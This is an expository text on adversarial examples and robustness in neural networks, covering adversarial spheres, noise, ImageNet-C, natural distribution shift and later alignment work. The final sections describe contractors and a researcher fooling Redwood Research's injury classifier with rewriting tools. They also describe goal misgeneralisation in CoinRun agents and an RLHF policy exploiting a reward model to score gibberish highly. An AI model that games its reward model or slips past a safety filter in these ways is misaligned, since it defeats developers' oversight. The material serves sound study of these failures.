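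The researchers trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and tested it on 20 million new ones, where it made no errors. They then searched for errors by moving random points along the inner sphere, and found them at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

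A simpler network shows how this can happen. Its boundary between the two answers is an ellipsoid,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation. The network is right everywhere if each $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its 500 values of $\alpha_i$ were outside this range. A random point on the inner sphere has small coordinates in every direction, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, and the individual mistakes cancel out. An attacker can instead move the point towards an axis where $\alpha_i$ is, say, 1.2. The sum then rises above 1 and the network places the point on the wrong sphere. With unlimited training data, the same network got all 500 values right.

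Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier for this task has the same difficulty. If it errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

For 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1 percent, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.10. For an error rate of one in a million, the limit is 0.21, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance. The networks trained in "Adversarial Spheres" came close to this limit, so on the spheres the only way to gain much resistance to small changes is to make fewer errors on ordinary inputs.

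With real images, a network has more room to become resistant without becoming more accurate. The researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that covers 1 percent of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.6 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so in principle its errors could lie much farther away at the same accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says this geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere.

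### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for a similar connection in networks that classify photographs. Suppose a linear classifier misreads a share $\mu$ of the copies of a picture after someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Since its boundary is flat, the nearest error is at a distance of

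$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The certified radius in randomised smoothing comes from the same geometry. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the noisy copies, the distance $d$ to the nearest error is 0.23. A noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is typically 5.54 from the original, and the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than that.

Neural networks aren't linear, but they behaved much as the formula predicts. For each test picture, the researchers found the noise level at which the network misread 1 percent of the copies, then used projected gradient descent (PGD) to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the prediction. In one example, noise made an ImageNet network call a panda a miniature poodle 0.1 percent of the time, which predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. (It also found an error with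 another label at 0.024, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped with noise and that training on noisy pictures gave some protection against small deliberate changes, as one would expect if the two kinds of error are so closely related. They also tested several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers, including the denoiser that won the NIPS contest, and none did better in noise than an undefended network. They recommended noise as a quick check on new defences, because measuring average accuracy in noise is much easier than finding the worst case.

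Their exception was the MNIST network of Mądry's group, which resists changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. With Gaussian noise of that size, it classified only 78 percent of digits correctly, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary network. With pepper noise on a fifth of the pixels, it classified 28 percent correctly, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary network. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, like the digit classifier in Jacobsen's example. Theory and experiments on photographs both support transfer to random noise, but a defence can also succeed through a method specific to its norm.

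### From one kind of attack to another

Resistance to changes limited in one norm might also carry over to other deliberate changes. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained networks on 100 of ImageNet's classes and attacked them with five kinds of change at several sizes, 32 attacks in all. Three kinds limited the size of the change in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. The fourth changed the numbers that JPEG compression uses to store a picture, and the fifth, an elastic attack, stretched and squeezed the picture.

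Some resistance transferred to other kinds of change. Networks trained against L2 changes were slightly worse at resisting L-infinity attacks than networks trained against L-infinity changes, but better at resisting every other kind of attack tested. Training against large elastic changes, however, made networks better at resisting those changes but worse at resisting all four other kinds. Kang and colleagues warned that a test with only one size of change can miss this harm, because it appears only when the changes used in training are large enough.

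Some of these losses may be unavoidable. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes a simple two-class task in which a classifier can gain some resistance to L-infinity changes or to L1 changes, but provably not to both at once. The classifier can resist L1 changes by ignoring one informative input that an L1 attacker could overwrite, but it must then rely on many weakly informative inputs, which an L-infinity attacker can shift at once. The proof concerns an artificial task, so it doesn't show how large the conflict is for photographs.

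Rotating or shifting a picture is a harder case for norm-bounded training because it can change many pixels by a large amount while leaving the picture easy to recognise. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width and height. They tested 775 versions of each picture, covering every combination of 31 angles and 25 positions, and counted the picture as correct only if the network classified every version correctly.

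| Ordinary network for | Accuracy on normal pictures (%) | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 76 | 31 |

Mądry was on this team too, and the researchers also tested networks trained with his group's L-infinity method. They concluded that resistance to pixel changes doesn't imply resistance to rotations and shifts, and called the two "largely orthogonal". Combining both kinds of change in one attack did more damage than using either alone.

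PGD works well as an attack on pixel changes because different starting points lead to similarly harmful results. It transferred poorly to rotations and shifts, where it often stopped at a version that was only slightly harmful, and trying all 775 versions worked much better. The network could learn to resist these changes, but only when its designers trained it on them. To save computation, Engstrom and colleagues trained it on the worst of ten random versions of each picture rather than searching all 775. Combined with a majority vote over several versions at test time, this raised ImageNet accuracy under the strongest attack to 56 percent, compared with 34 percent for a network trained on random rotations and shifts.

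*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) made this a general test, using attacks that the designer of a defence hasn't prepared for. These include simulated fog and snow that the attacker shapes to confuse the model as much as possible. Such attacks are closer to the ordinary winter conditions a self-driving car might meet, though real snow isn't shaped to confuse the model.

### Noise, blur and fog

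ImageNet-C is the standard test of robustness to image corruptions that no adversary has chosen. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, partly because the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. Researchers are supposed to train their networks without these 75 corruptions and then report average performance on them.

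Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score compares each network with a baseline, AlexNet. For corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ for the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 kinds, written as a percentage. ResNet-50, a newer network, improved on AlexNet with an mCE of 76.7, but it also made fewer errors on undamaged pictures, 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much the damage raised each network's error rate, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Larger networks with newer designs did better on both measures.

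*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that the ImageNet-C benchmark has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur but no rotations, shifts or objects that block the view. Its published files have also gone through light JPEG compression, which a person can hardly see but which can greatly affect a network's accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a network trained on noisy pictures. It got 57 percent right when they added severe noise to ImageNet pictures directly, but 10 percent on the published files with the same kind of noise.

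Adversarial training helped with some kinds of image damage and hurt with others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared networks on a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. AutoAugment, in the last column, is a mixture of image alterations that its designers chose to raise clean accuracy, from which Yin and colleagues removed those that also appear in the benchmark.

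| CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary training (%) | Adversarial training (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 87 | 97 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 85 | 81 |
| Brightness | 95 | 87 | 96 |
| Contrast | 82 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 73 | 95 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 81 | 86 |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77 to 81 percent but worsened the mCE from 100 to 108. Both can happen because the mCE compares a network's errors with those of a baseline, here the ordinary network, separately for each corruption. Adversarial training more than halved the errors on glass blur, from 43 to 20 percent, but nearly tripled those on fog, from 10 to 27 percent, so the better choice of network depends on which corruptions a designer expects. In Ford's comparison, the ordinary network was 86 percent accurate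 under the most severe loss of contrast, while the adversarially trained one was 55 percent accurate. Training on random noise, which takes far less computation than adversarial training, did about as well on average and lost a similar amount of accuracy on fog. It did much worse on contrast, with only 19 percent accuracy at the most severe level.

Yin and colleagues explained this pattern in terms of spatial frequency. Fine texture in a picture consists of high frequencies, and gradual changes, such as shading, consist of low ones. Noise and most kinds of blur mainly affect the high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast mainly affect the low ones. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies, so it handles noise and most blur better but fog and contrast changes worse. The researchers tested this by adding patterns of a single frequency to pictures. The ordinary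 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, and the adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest.

Frequency doesn't fully explain the results. Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog made performance on fog worse, when it should have helped if only frequency mattered. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74 to 46 percent. Yin's group suspected that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because broad patterns carry so much of the information in natural pictures.

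Hendrycks and Dietterich had a more favourable result on ImageNet-P, a dataset they built from short sequences in which a picture tilts, slides or brightens slightly from frame to frame. They counted how often a network's prediction changed. On a version with small pictures, the predictions of a network trained with adversarial logit pairing changed 41 percent less often than those of a network trained without it. The method therefore made the network steadier under small everyday changes, even though other researchers had already broken it as a defence against attackers.

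### Bugs or features

Why should training against invisible changes affect how a network handles fog at all? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks are easy to fool because they rely on real patterns in the data that people don't notice. They called any number that can be computed from a picture a feature, $f(x)$. With two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

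$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even a fragile one. Brightness in the old story about tanks is a similar feature.

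Their main experiment trained a network on labels that look wrong:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and pick another class, say "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary network answers "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

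The new network reached 63.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the researchers picked the new classes at random, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 95.3 percent for normal training. It should have learned nothing useful if the small changes only exploited quirks of the first network. In a harder version, every image in a class got the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to wrong answers. The network still reached 43.7 percent, so it must have learned something from the small changes that also applied to real cats.

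Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training pictures to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks, had good accuracy both on normal pictures and under attack. Their account also explains why errors carry over between networks, as Szegedy's group had found in networks trained on two halves of MNIST. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile features.

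Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks replied that this was a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models fail on new data because they rely on superficial correlations. They cited networks that reach 50 percent accuracy on ImageNet using only fine detail, in pictures that look plain grey to a person. They thought adversarial training shifted the reliance to different superficial patterns instead of removing it, which is why it could lower accuracy on images with added fog or altered contrast. They urged researchers to stop concentrating on small gradient-based changes and to build harder and more varied tests. Ilyas's group agreed that norm-bounded changes are a very small part of what a model should withstand, but noted that most people had previously regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear in better models.

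Later work has qualified the original result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way ordinary features are, and examines whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. Ilyas's group had allowed for such bugs, since a colleague had already constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns little. The distinction matters for transfer because teaching a network to ignore a fragile pattern may help wherever that pattern changes, but removing an isolated blind spot probably helps only there.

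Adversarial training also seems to move networks closer to human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who trained ImageNet networks to resist L2 changes of up to 1, 3 or 10. They then computed changes of up to 30 that altered these networks' answers, and showed the altered pictures to people for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes altered people's answers too, even though they were small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two unrelated ImageNet pictures. Random changes of size 30 had no effect on people. Unlike ordinary networks under attack, the trained networks evidently relied on some of the same visible features as people do. That could well help with unfamiliar pictures, but the experiment didn't test it.

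### New photographs of the same things

Noise and artificial fog are still changes that a program makes to existing images. *Concrete Problems* was concerned with a system that encounters different data because the world is different. The closest large test of this is *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Its natural shifts used only unmodified images, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but every ordinary network in the study did worse on ImageNetV2.

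A network that is better on the old photographs is usually better on the new ones too, so a simple comparison would give a defence credit for ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve, $\beta$, that predicts a standard network's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the old. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

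Suppose standard networks with 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet usually get 63 percent on the new photographs. A defended network that gets 75 and 66 percent then has an effective robustness of 3 points. But if the same network got 80 and 68 percent without the defence, the defence lowered its accuracy on both sets of images. The researchers therefore also measured relative robustness, the defence's effect on accuracy on the new photographs, which is −2 points here. A useful defence needs both effective and relative robustness to be positive.

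On the new photographs in ImageNetV2, resistance to norm-bounded attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). For resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and fog, the correlation was 0.24. Some models did very well on the artificial tests but showed no benefit on the new photographs.

Adversarially trained networks did better when the test used neighbouring video frames. In this test, a network must correctly classify both a frame and the hardest of the nearby frames, which all look much alike to a person. This is perhaps the natural test most like a norm-bounded attack, since it looks for the worst case among small changes. The defended networks beat the prediction by an average of 6.7 points on one collection of videos and 4.9 on another. They lost less accuracy between easy and hard frames, but the defence had also lowered their ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50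 networks with the defence were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on the worst frames of the two collections than the same networks without it.

The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One network trained against PGD attacks passed both of Taori's tests, scoring 22.7 points above the prediction and 5.7 points above its undefended counterpart. A painting changes an object's texture much more than its shape, so a network that relies less on fine detail might be expected to classify it more accurately. Norm-bounded training can therefore help with a large natural shift when the shift damages features that the network has learned to ignore. The study provides no evidence that such training prepares a network for new data in general.

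Seven natural shifts, plus ImageNet-R and a collection of sketches, are a small sample, and all involve the kinds of object found in ImageNet. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) followed in December with a benchmark of shifts that occur "in the wild". Realistic data of this kind often has to come from people who work with it, and the paper's 23 authors include people at a drug company and at a French agricultural research institute.

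### More data, and more varied data

In Taori's study, only training on much larger and more varied collections of pictures improved effective robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 were small. A network trained on 11,000 of ImageNet's classes instead of the usual 1,000 exceeded its predicted accuracy there by 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures exceeded theirs by 1.5. In the best case, extra data reduced the fall in accuracy between the old and new photographs from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The effect was much larger on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points.

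Training on more pictures didn't guarantee that a network would do better than predicted. One network trained on 300 million of Google's pictures did slightly worse than predicted on ImageNetV2. Taori's group also trained networks on smaller samples of ImageNet, with as little as a thirty-second of the pictures or an eighth of the classes. These networks were less accurate, but their accuracy on the new photographs was no lower than the curve predicted. More pictures from the same source seem to move a network along the curve rather than above it. The group suspected that variety matters more than size, though they noted that ImageNet may be too small to show the benefit of size.

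Training data also helped with resistance to small perturbations. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 defence, from Bartoldson's group, trained on 300 million synthetic images. But those images imitate CIFAR-10, and the network trained on versions of them perturbed within the same norm bound that the test uses. A higher score on that test therefore gives little reason to expect better results on images from another source. Taori's best networks needed more varied photographs to improve on such images.

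## What alignment researchers found missing, and the replies

A robustness score usually treats all wrong labels alike, so mistaking one breed of dog for another lowers it as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have complained that such scores miss the failures that worry them most. But some also think adversarial examples matter a great deal for their work, because many plans for controlling a powerful AI system depend on a second network that the first might learn to fool.

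### Failures that must not happen even once

Paul Christiano published *Learning with catastrophes* in May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote. It defines a catastrophe as something so harmful that people won't accept it "even a single time". Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian.

In Christiano's model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, and in each one it receives a reward between 0 and 1 and produces a transcript of what it observed and did. During training, the developers can show any transcript, including an invented one, to a judge who decides whether it is catastrophic. Once the agent is in use, there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The judge should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible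 decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope.

We can compare this with the norm-bounded problem by writing down what an adversary has to find in each case. Against a classifier $f$, the adversary needs a change $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta)\neq y$$

Against Christiano's agent $A$, it needs a situation $e$ with

$$C(\tau_{A,e})=1$$

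where $\tau_{A,e}$ is the transcript that $A$ produces in $e$, and $C$ is 1 if the judge calls it catastrophic. The norm-bounded adversary can try only a narrow range of inputs but wins with any error. Christiano's adversary can try any plausible situation but wins only with a disaster. A robot that drops one cup in ten could pass Christiano's test, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy could fail it.

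With unlimited time, a developer could make an agent safe by searching through every possible situation before each episode. Whenever the search found a catastrophe, the developer would add the transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and start again. Christiano argued that this must eventually succeed if the agent is a competent learner, but the search would take far too long. If the environment can do one of two things at each of 100 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sequences of events. The practical substitute is adversarial training without a norm bound, in which a second agent controls the environment and earns a reward for every catastrophe it causes.

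The model assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe in every situation. A commenter pointed out that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes, since some situations end in disaster regardless of what the agent does. The judge therefore has to assess the agent's decisions based on what the agent could have known, which is much harder than checking a label.

Christiano returned to the subject in 2018 and explained why testing alone is unlikely to be enough. Suppose it takes $2^N$ seconds to find a system's $N$th failure. A tester who searches for a year will find 24 failures. If a million copies of the system then run for a year, each encountering new situations as fast as the tester did, together they will reach the 44th.

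Christiano also distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system handles something new badly, perhaps to an attacker's advantage. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but uses its abilities for a purpose nobody intended. Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but hoped that developers could rule out malign ones. A panda labelled as a gibbon is a benign failure, so most research on adversarial examples addressed errors that Christiano was willing to tolerate. Even so, Christiano listed the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method and work on certified defences among the techniques that might help against malign failures.

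### Redwood's injury filter

In the 2022 podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, from AXRP, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two problems: giving a system good feedback when people can't easily tell whether it acted well, and preventing catastrophic failures. Ziegler worked on the second problem at the nonprofit Redwood Research, in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes an attempt to make one kind of failure extremely rare.

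Their system received three sentences of a story and had to add one in which nobody got hurt. A language model wrote candidate sentences, and a classifier estimated the chance that each introduced an injury and rejected those above a threshold. A "catastrophe" was an injury that got past the classifier. The researchers chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training. They set no limit on how an attacker could word the text, and noted that most comparable work on images restricted attacks to a norm ball.

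They built the classifier in stages:

1. Contractors labelled 166,210 passages, made from fan fiction and machine-written continuations. About 10 percent contained an injury. The first classifier learned from these.
2. Contractors wrote passages by hand that described an injury but received a low score. This stage added 1,492 labelled passages.
3. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful attacks, which added 12,514.
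4. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

After each round of attacks, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. The classifier could be very strict because the language model could generate another sentence whenever one was rejected. The final version rejected anything with an estimated injury risk above 0.18 percent, including about a quarter of harmless passages. Human raters still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

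Adversarial training made attacks slower. Contractors with the rewriting tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the first classifier and 26 to fool the last. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. But on 100,033 new passages not written as attacks, the first and last classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries.

This test was too small to detect an improvement at such low rates. To be 95 percent confident that a classifier misses fewer than one injury in a million, the team would have needed to test it on about 3 million injurious passages without a single miss. Injuries made up 2.4 percent of the test passages, so contractors would have had to label more than 120 million passages. A norm-bounded test avoids this labeling by copying labels from the original pictures, but that does not work for a story in which any sentence may describe an injury.

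Redwood had hoped for a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, but it soon admitted that its first announcement had been too positive. After 40 minutes with the tool, a member of the team produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the risk of injury at 0.10 percent, low enough to let it through. The team thought one reason was that its contractors had aimed for the lowest possible score. This led them to write borderline cases, such as a remark hinting at violence the day before, so the classifier had few blatant failures to learn from. The team also suspected that part of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the team's own attack tools.

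The results don't show that adversarial training can't work without a norm bound, and Redwood didn't think they did. The classifier had only 304 million parameters and hadn't learned to fit the attacks in its training data. It failed mostly because it misunderstood sentences, which is a benign failure. Redwood concluded that a better test would use a task in which only a capable system could cause the catastrophe. It moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, again with no restriction on the attacker, but stopped after several months because progress was slower than it wanted.

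Others kept Christiano's goal and looked for different methods. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's standard of a model that "always behaves acceptably" and earns a high reward on average. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* tries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\,[\,C(M(x))\,]$$

where $M$ is the model, $D$ the distribution of its inputs and $C$ a detector that is too expensive to run on everything the model produces. If such an estimate were reliable, developers could learn that a disaster was too likely without first having to find an input that causes it.

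### A capable agent with the wrong goal

Redwood's classifier let injuries through because it didn't understand them. An agent can also understand its surroundings well and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it was trained on. The researchers contrasted this with a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible at all. (The gridworld agents that walked into lava when somebody moved the bridge look more like the latter.)

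Their main example was CoinRun, a simple video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent avoided the hazards as skilfully as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Running right had earned the same reward in training as seeking the coin and was apparently easier to learn.

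A score alone can hide this. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent seems to have picked up most of its coins in passing, and its small advantage may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues needed a definition that separates a wrong goal from plain incompetence. For an agent's behaviour $\tau$, they compared two probabilities:

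$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, is the probability of seeing this behaviour from an agent that pursues some reward $R$, averaged over possible rewards. The second is the probability of seeing it from an arbitrary policy $d$ that has not been optimised for anything. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two on average. An arbitrary policy is very unlikely to avoid every hazard and reach the end of a long level, but it could easily fall into the first pit. Whether a behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on the weights $\eta$, which somebody has to choose, so the definition works better in a small gridworld than for a large system.

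More varied training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun, and placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels was enough. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But the designers have to know what to vary. In hindsight, the coin's position is an obvious choice, as is the weather in the army's tank pictures.

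One might object that the agent did nothing wrong, since its training never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. That objection is fair for another of the experiments, in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89 percent of the time, and nothing in its training made the red line a better answer. Taylor's group at MIRI would have wanted such an agent to ask which object it should reach.

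But ambiguous data can't be the whole explanation. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position over a larger area during training, going to the corner no longer always worked, but the agent still relied on the location until the area was quite large. In a game where only opening chests earned a reward, the agent had trained with too few keys. Given plenty of keys, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though collecting them all first gained it nothing.

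A norm-bounded test would not have revealed any of this. Changing each pixel by 8/255 can't move a coin, and an agent whose behaviour was unaffected by such changes would still run past it. Langosco and colleagues consider wrong goals more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skill to reach very bad outcomes. Their agents only lost points in a game, so the experiments show that the failure exists but don't test the argument that it would be dangerous in more powerful systems.

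### The errors left over after training

Alex Ray, who co-wrote the paper behind Safety Gym, objected to how people advertised research on small perturbations. Ray recalled rooms full of conference posters on variations of epsilon-ball attacks and defences, nearly all with claims that the work would help with AI safety, alignment or generalisation. Ray thought nearly all of those claims were wrong.

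Ray's main objection to adversarial training also applies without a norm bound. A research team finds errors, trains the model on them, and the errors go away. This makes the model more capable but leaves the errors the team couldn't find. Suppose a model has 100 dangerous failures and the team can find 90. After training, 10 are left, so the model is much safer. But the team's tests now find nothing, and if the team takes this as evidence that the model is safe, it may use the model in ways it would never have risked when it knew about the 90.

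Ray also conjectured that training adds errors as well as removing them. Some of the adversarial examples that work on a finished network didn't work on it at the start of training, and adversarial training might remove one kind while adding another. The evidence is mixed. Kang's group had found that training against one kind of change could make a network either weaker or stronger against others. Redwood's experiment counts against the conjecture. The attacks that fooled its last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of those weaknesses must have existed already.

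Ray described the conjecture as wild and was willing to change position if experiments showed that adversarial training reduces the total number of errors. Ray also allowed that training against a strong enough adversary with a wide enough choice of attacks might eventually leave nothing in a model to exploit, and that adversarial training had some place in a large toolkit. Ray firmly concluded only that it isn't a good path to aligned AI.

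### Long tails and attackers under one heading

Some researchers who cared about safety did not want to separate the two subjects. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a new list of research problems in four parts: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the use of machine learning to reduce wider risks such as cyberattacks. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on *Concrete Problems*, helped write it.

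Robustness here covers both rare events and attackers. Rare events make up the "long tail" of a distribution, where each event is improbable but there are many of them. A self-driving car has to recognise stop signs that are tilted or partly hidden, but it should ignore one on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper also mentions the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and temporarily wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Systems can therefore help cause the unusual events they face, which a fixed set of test pictures can't represent.

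Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers studying adversarial attacks not to focus too heavily on small norm-bounded changes, or on any other single simplification. They wanted more work on attacks that people can see and on those that a defence hasn't prepared for. They also asked researchers to study "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight but books one to the wrong city. Including these errors brings goal misgeneralisation under robustness as well.

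The paper suggests that work on the worst cases an attacker can produce might also help with the worst cases that arise by chance. Its wording is cautious ("may also be made more robust"), and the earlier experiments on fog, contrast and new photographs justify that caution. *Concrete Problems* had made two demands about distribution shift, and the paper moves one of them, that models recognise unfamiliar inputs and report calibrated confidence, to monitoring. The robustness chapter therefore again covers only half of the original problem.

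### When the system in training is the attacker

A stronger argument for relevance doesn't require a human attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, points out that most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper networks to train or check it. If training rewards the main system for scoring well with a helper, the main system will tend to find the helper's mistakes.

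The usual way of training chatbots is an example. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to predict how much they would like any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the main system, or policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Projected gradient descent searches for a picture that raises a classifier's loss, and reinforcement learning similarly searches for text that raises the reward model's score. If $\pi_0$ is the policy before this training and $\hat r(y)$ is the reward model's score for an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

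$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

Suppose the original policy gives a good answer one time in 100, and the reward model correctly scores it 9. One time in a million, the policy produces gibberish that people would score 0 but the reward model scores 12. The reward model's average error is tiny because the gibberish is so rare. Without a penalty, however, the policy with the highest reward produces the gibberish every time. The penalty for always giving one answer is $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how rare that answer was under the original policy. That logarithm is 13.8 for the gibberish and 4.6 for the good answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the gibberish still scores higher after the penalty, at 10.6 to 8.5. With $\beta=0.5$, the good answer scores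 higher, at 6.7 to 5.1.

The penalty plays a role a little like epsilon's. Developers can enforce the penalty because they control the attacker's training, whereas epsilon in the norm-bounded threat model is an assumption about an outside attacker, who may ignore it. The penalty also limits performance, because a policy that has to stay close to where it started can't improve very much.

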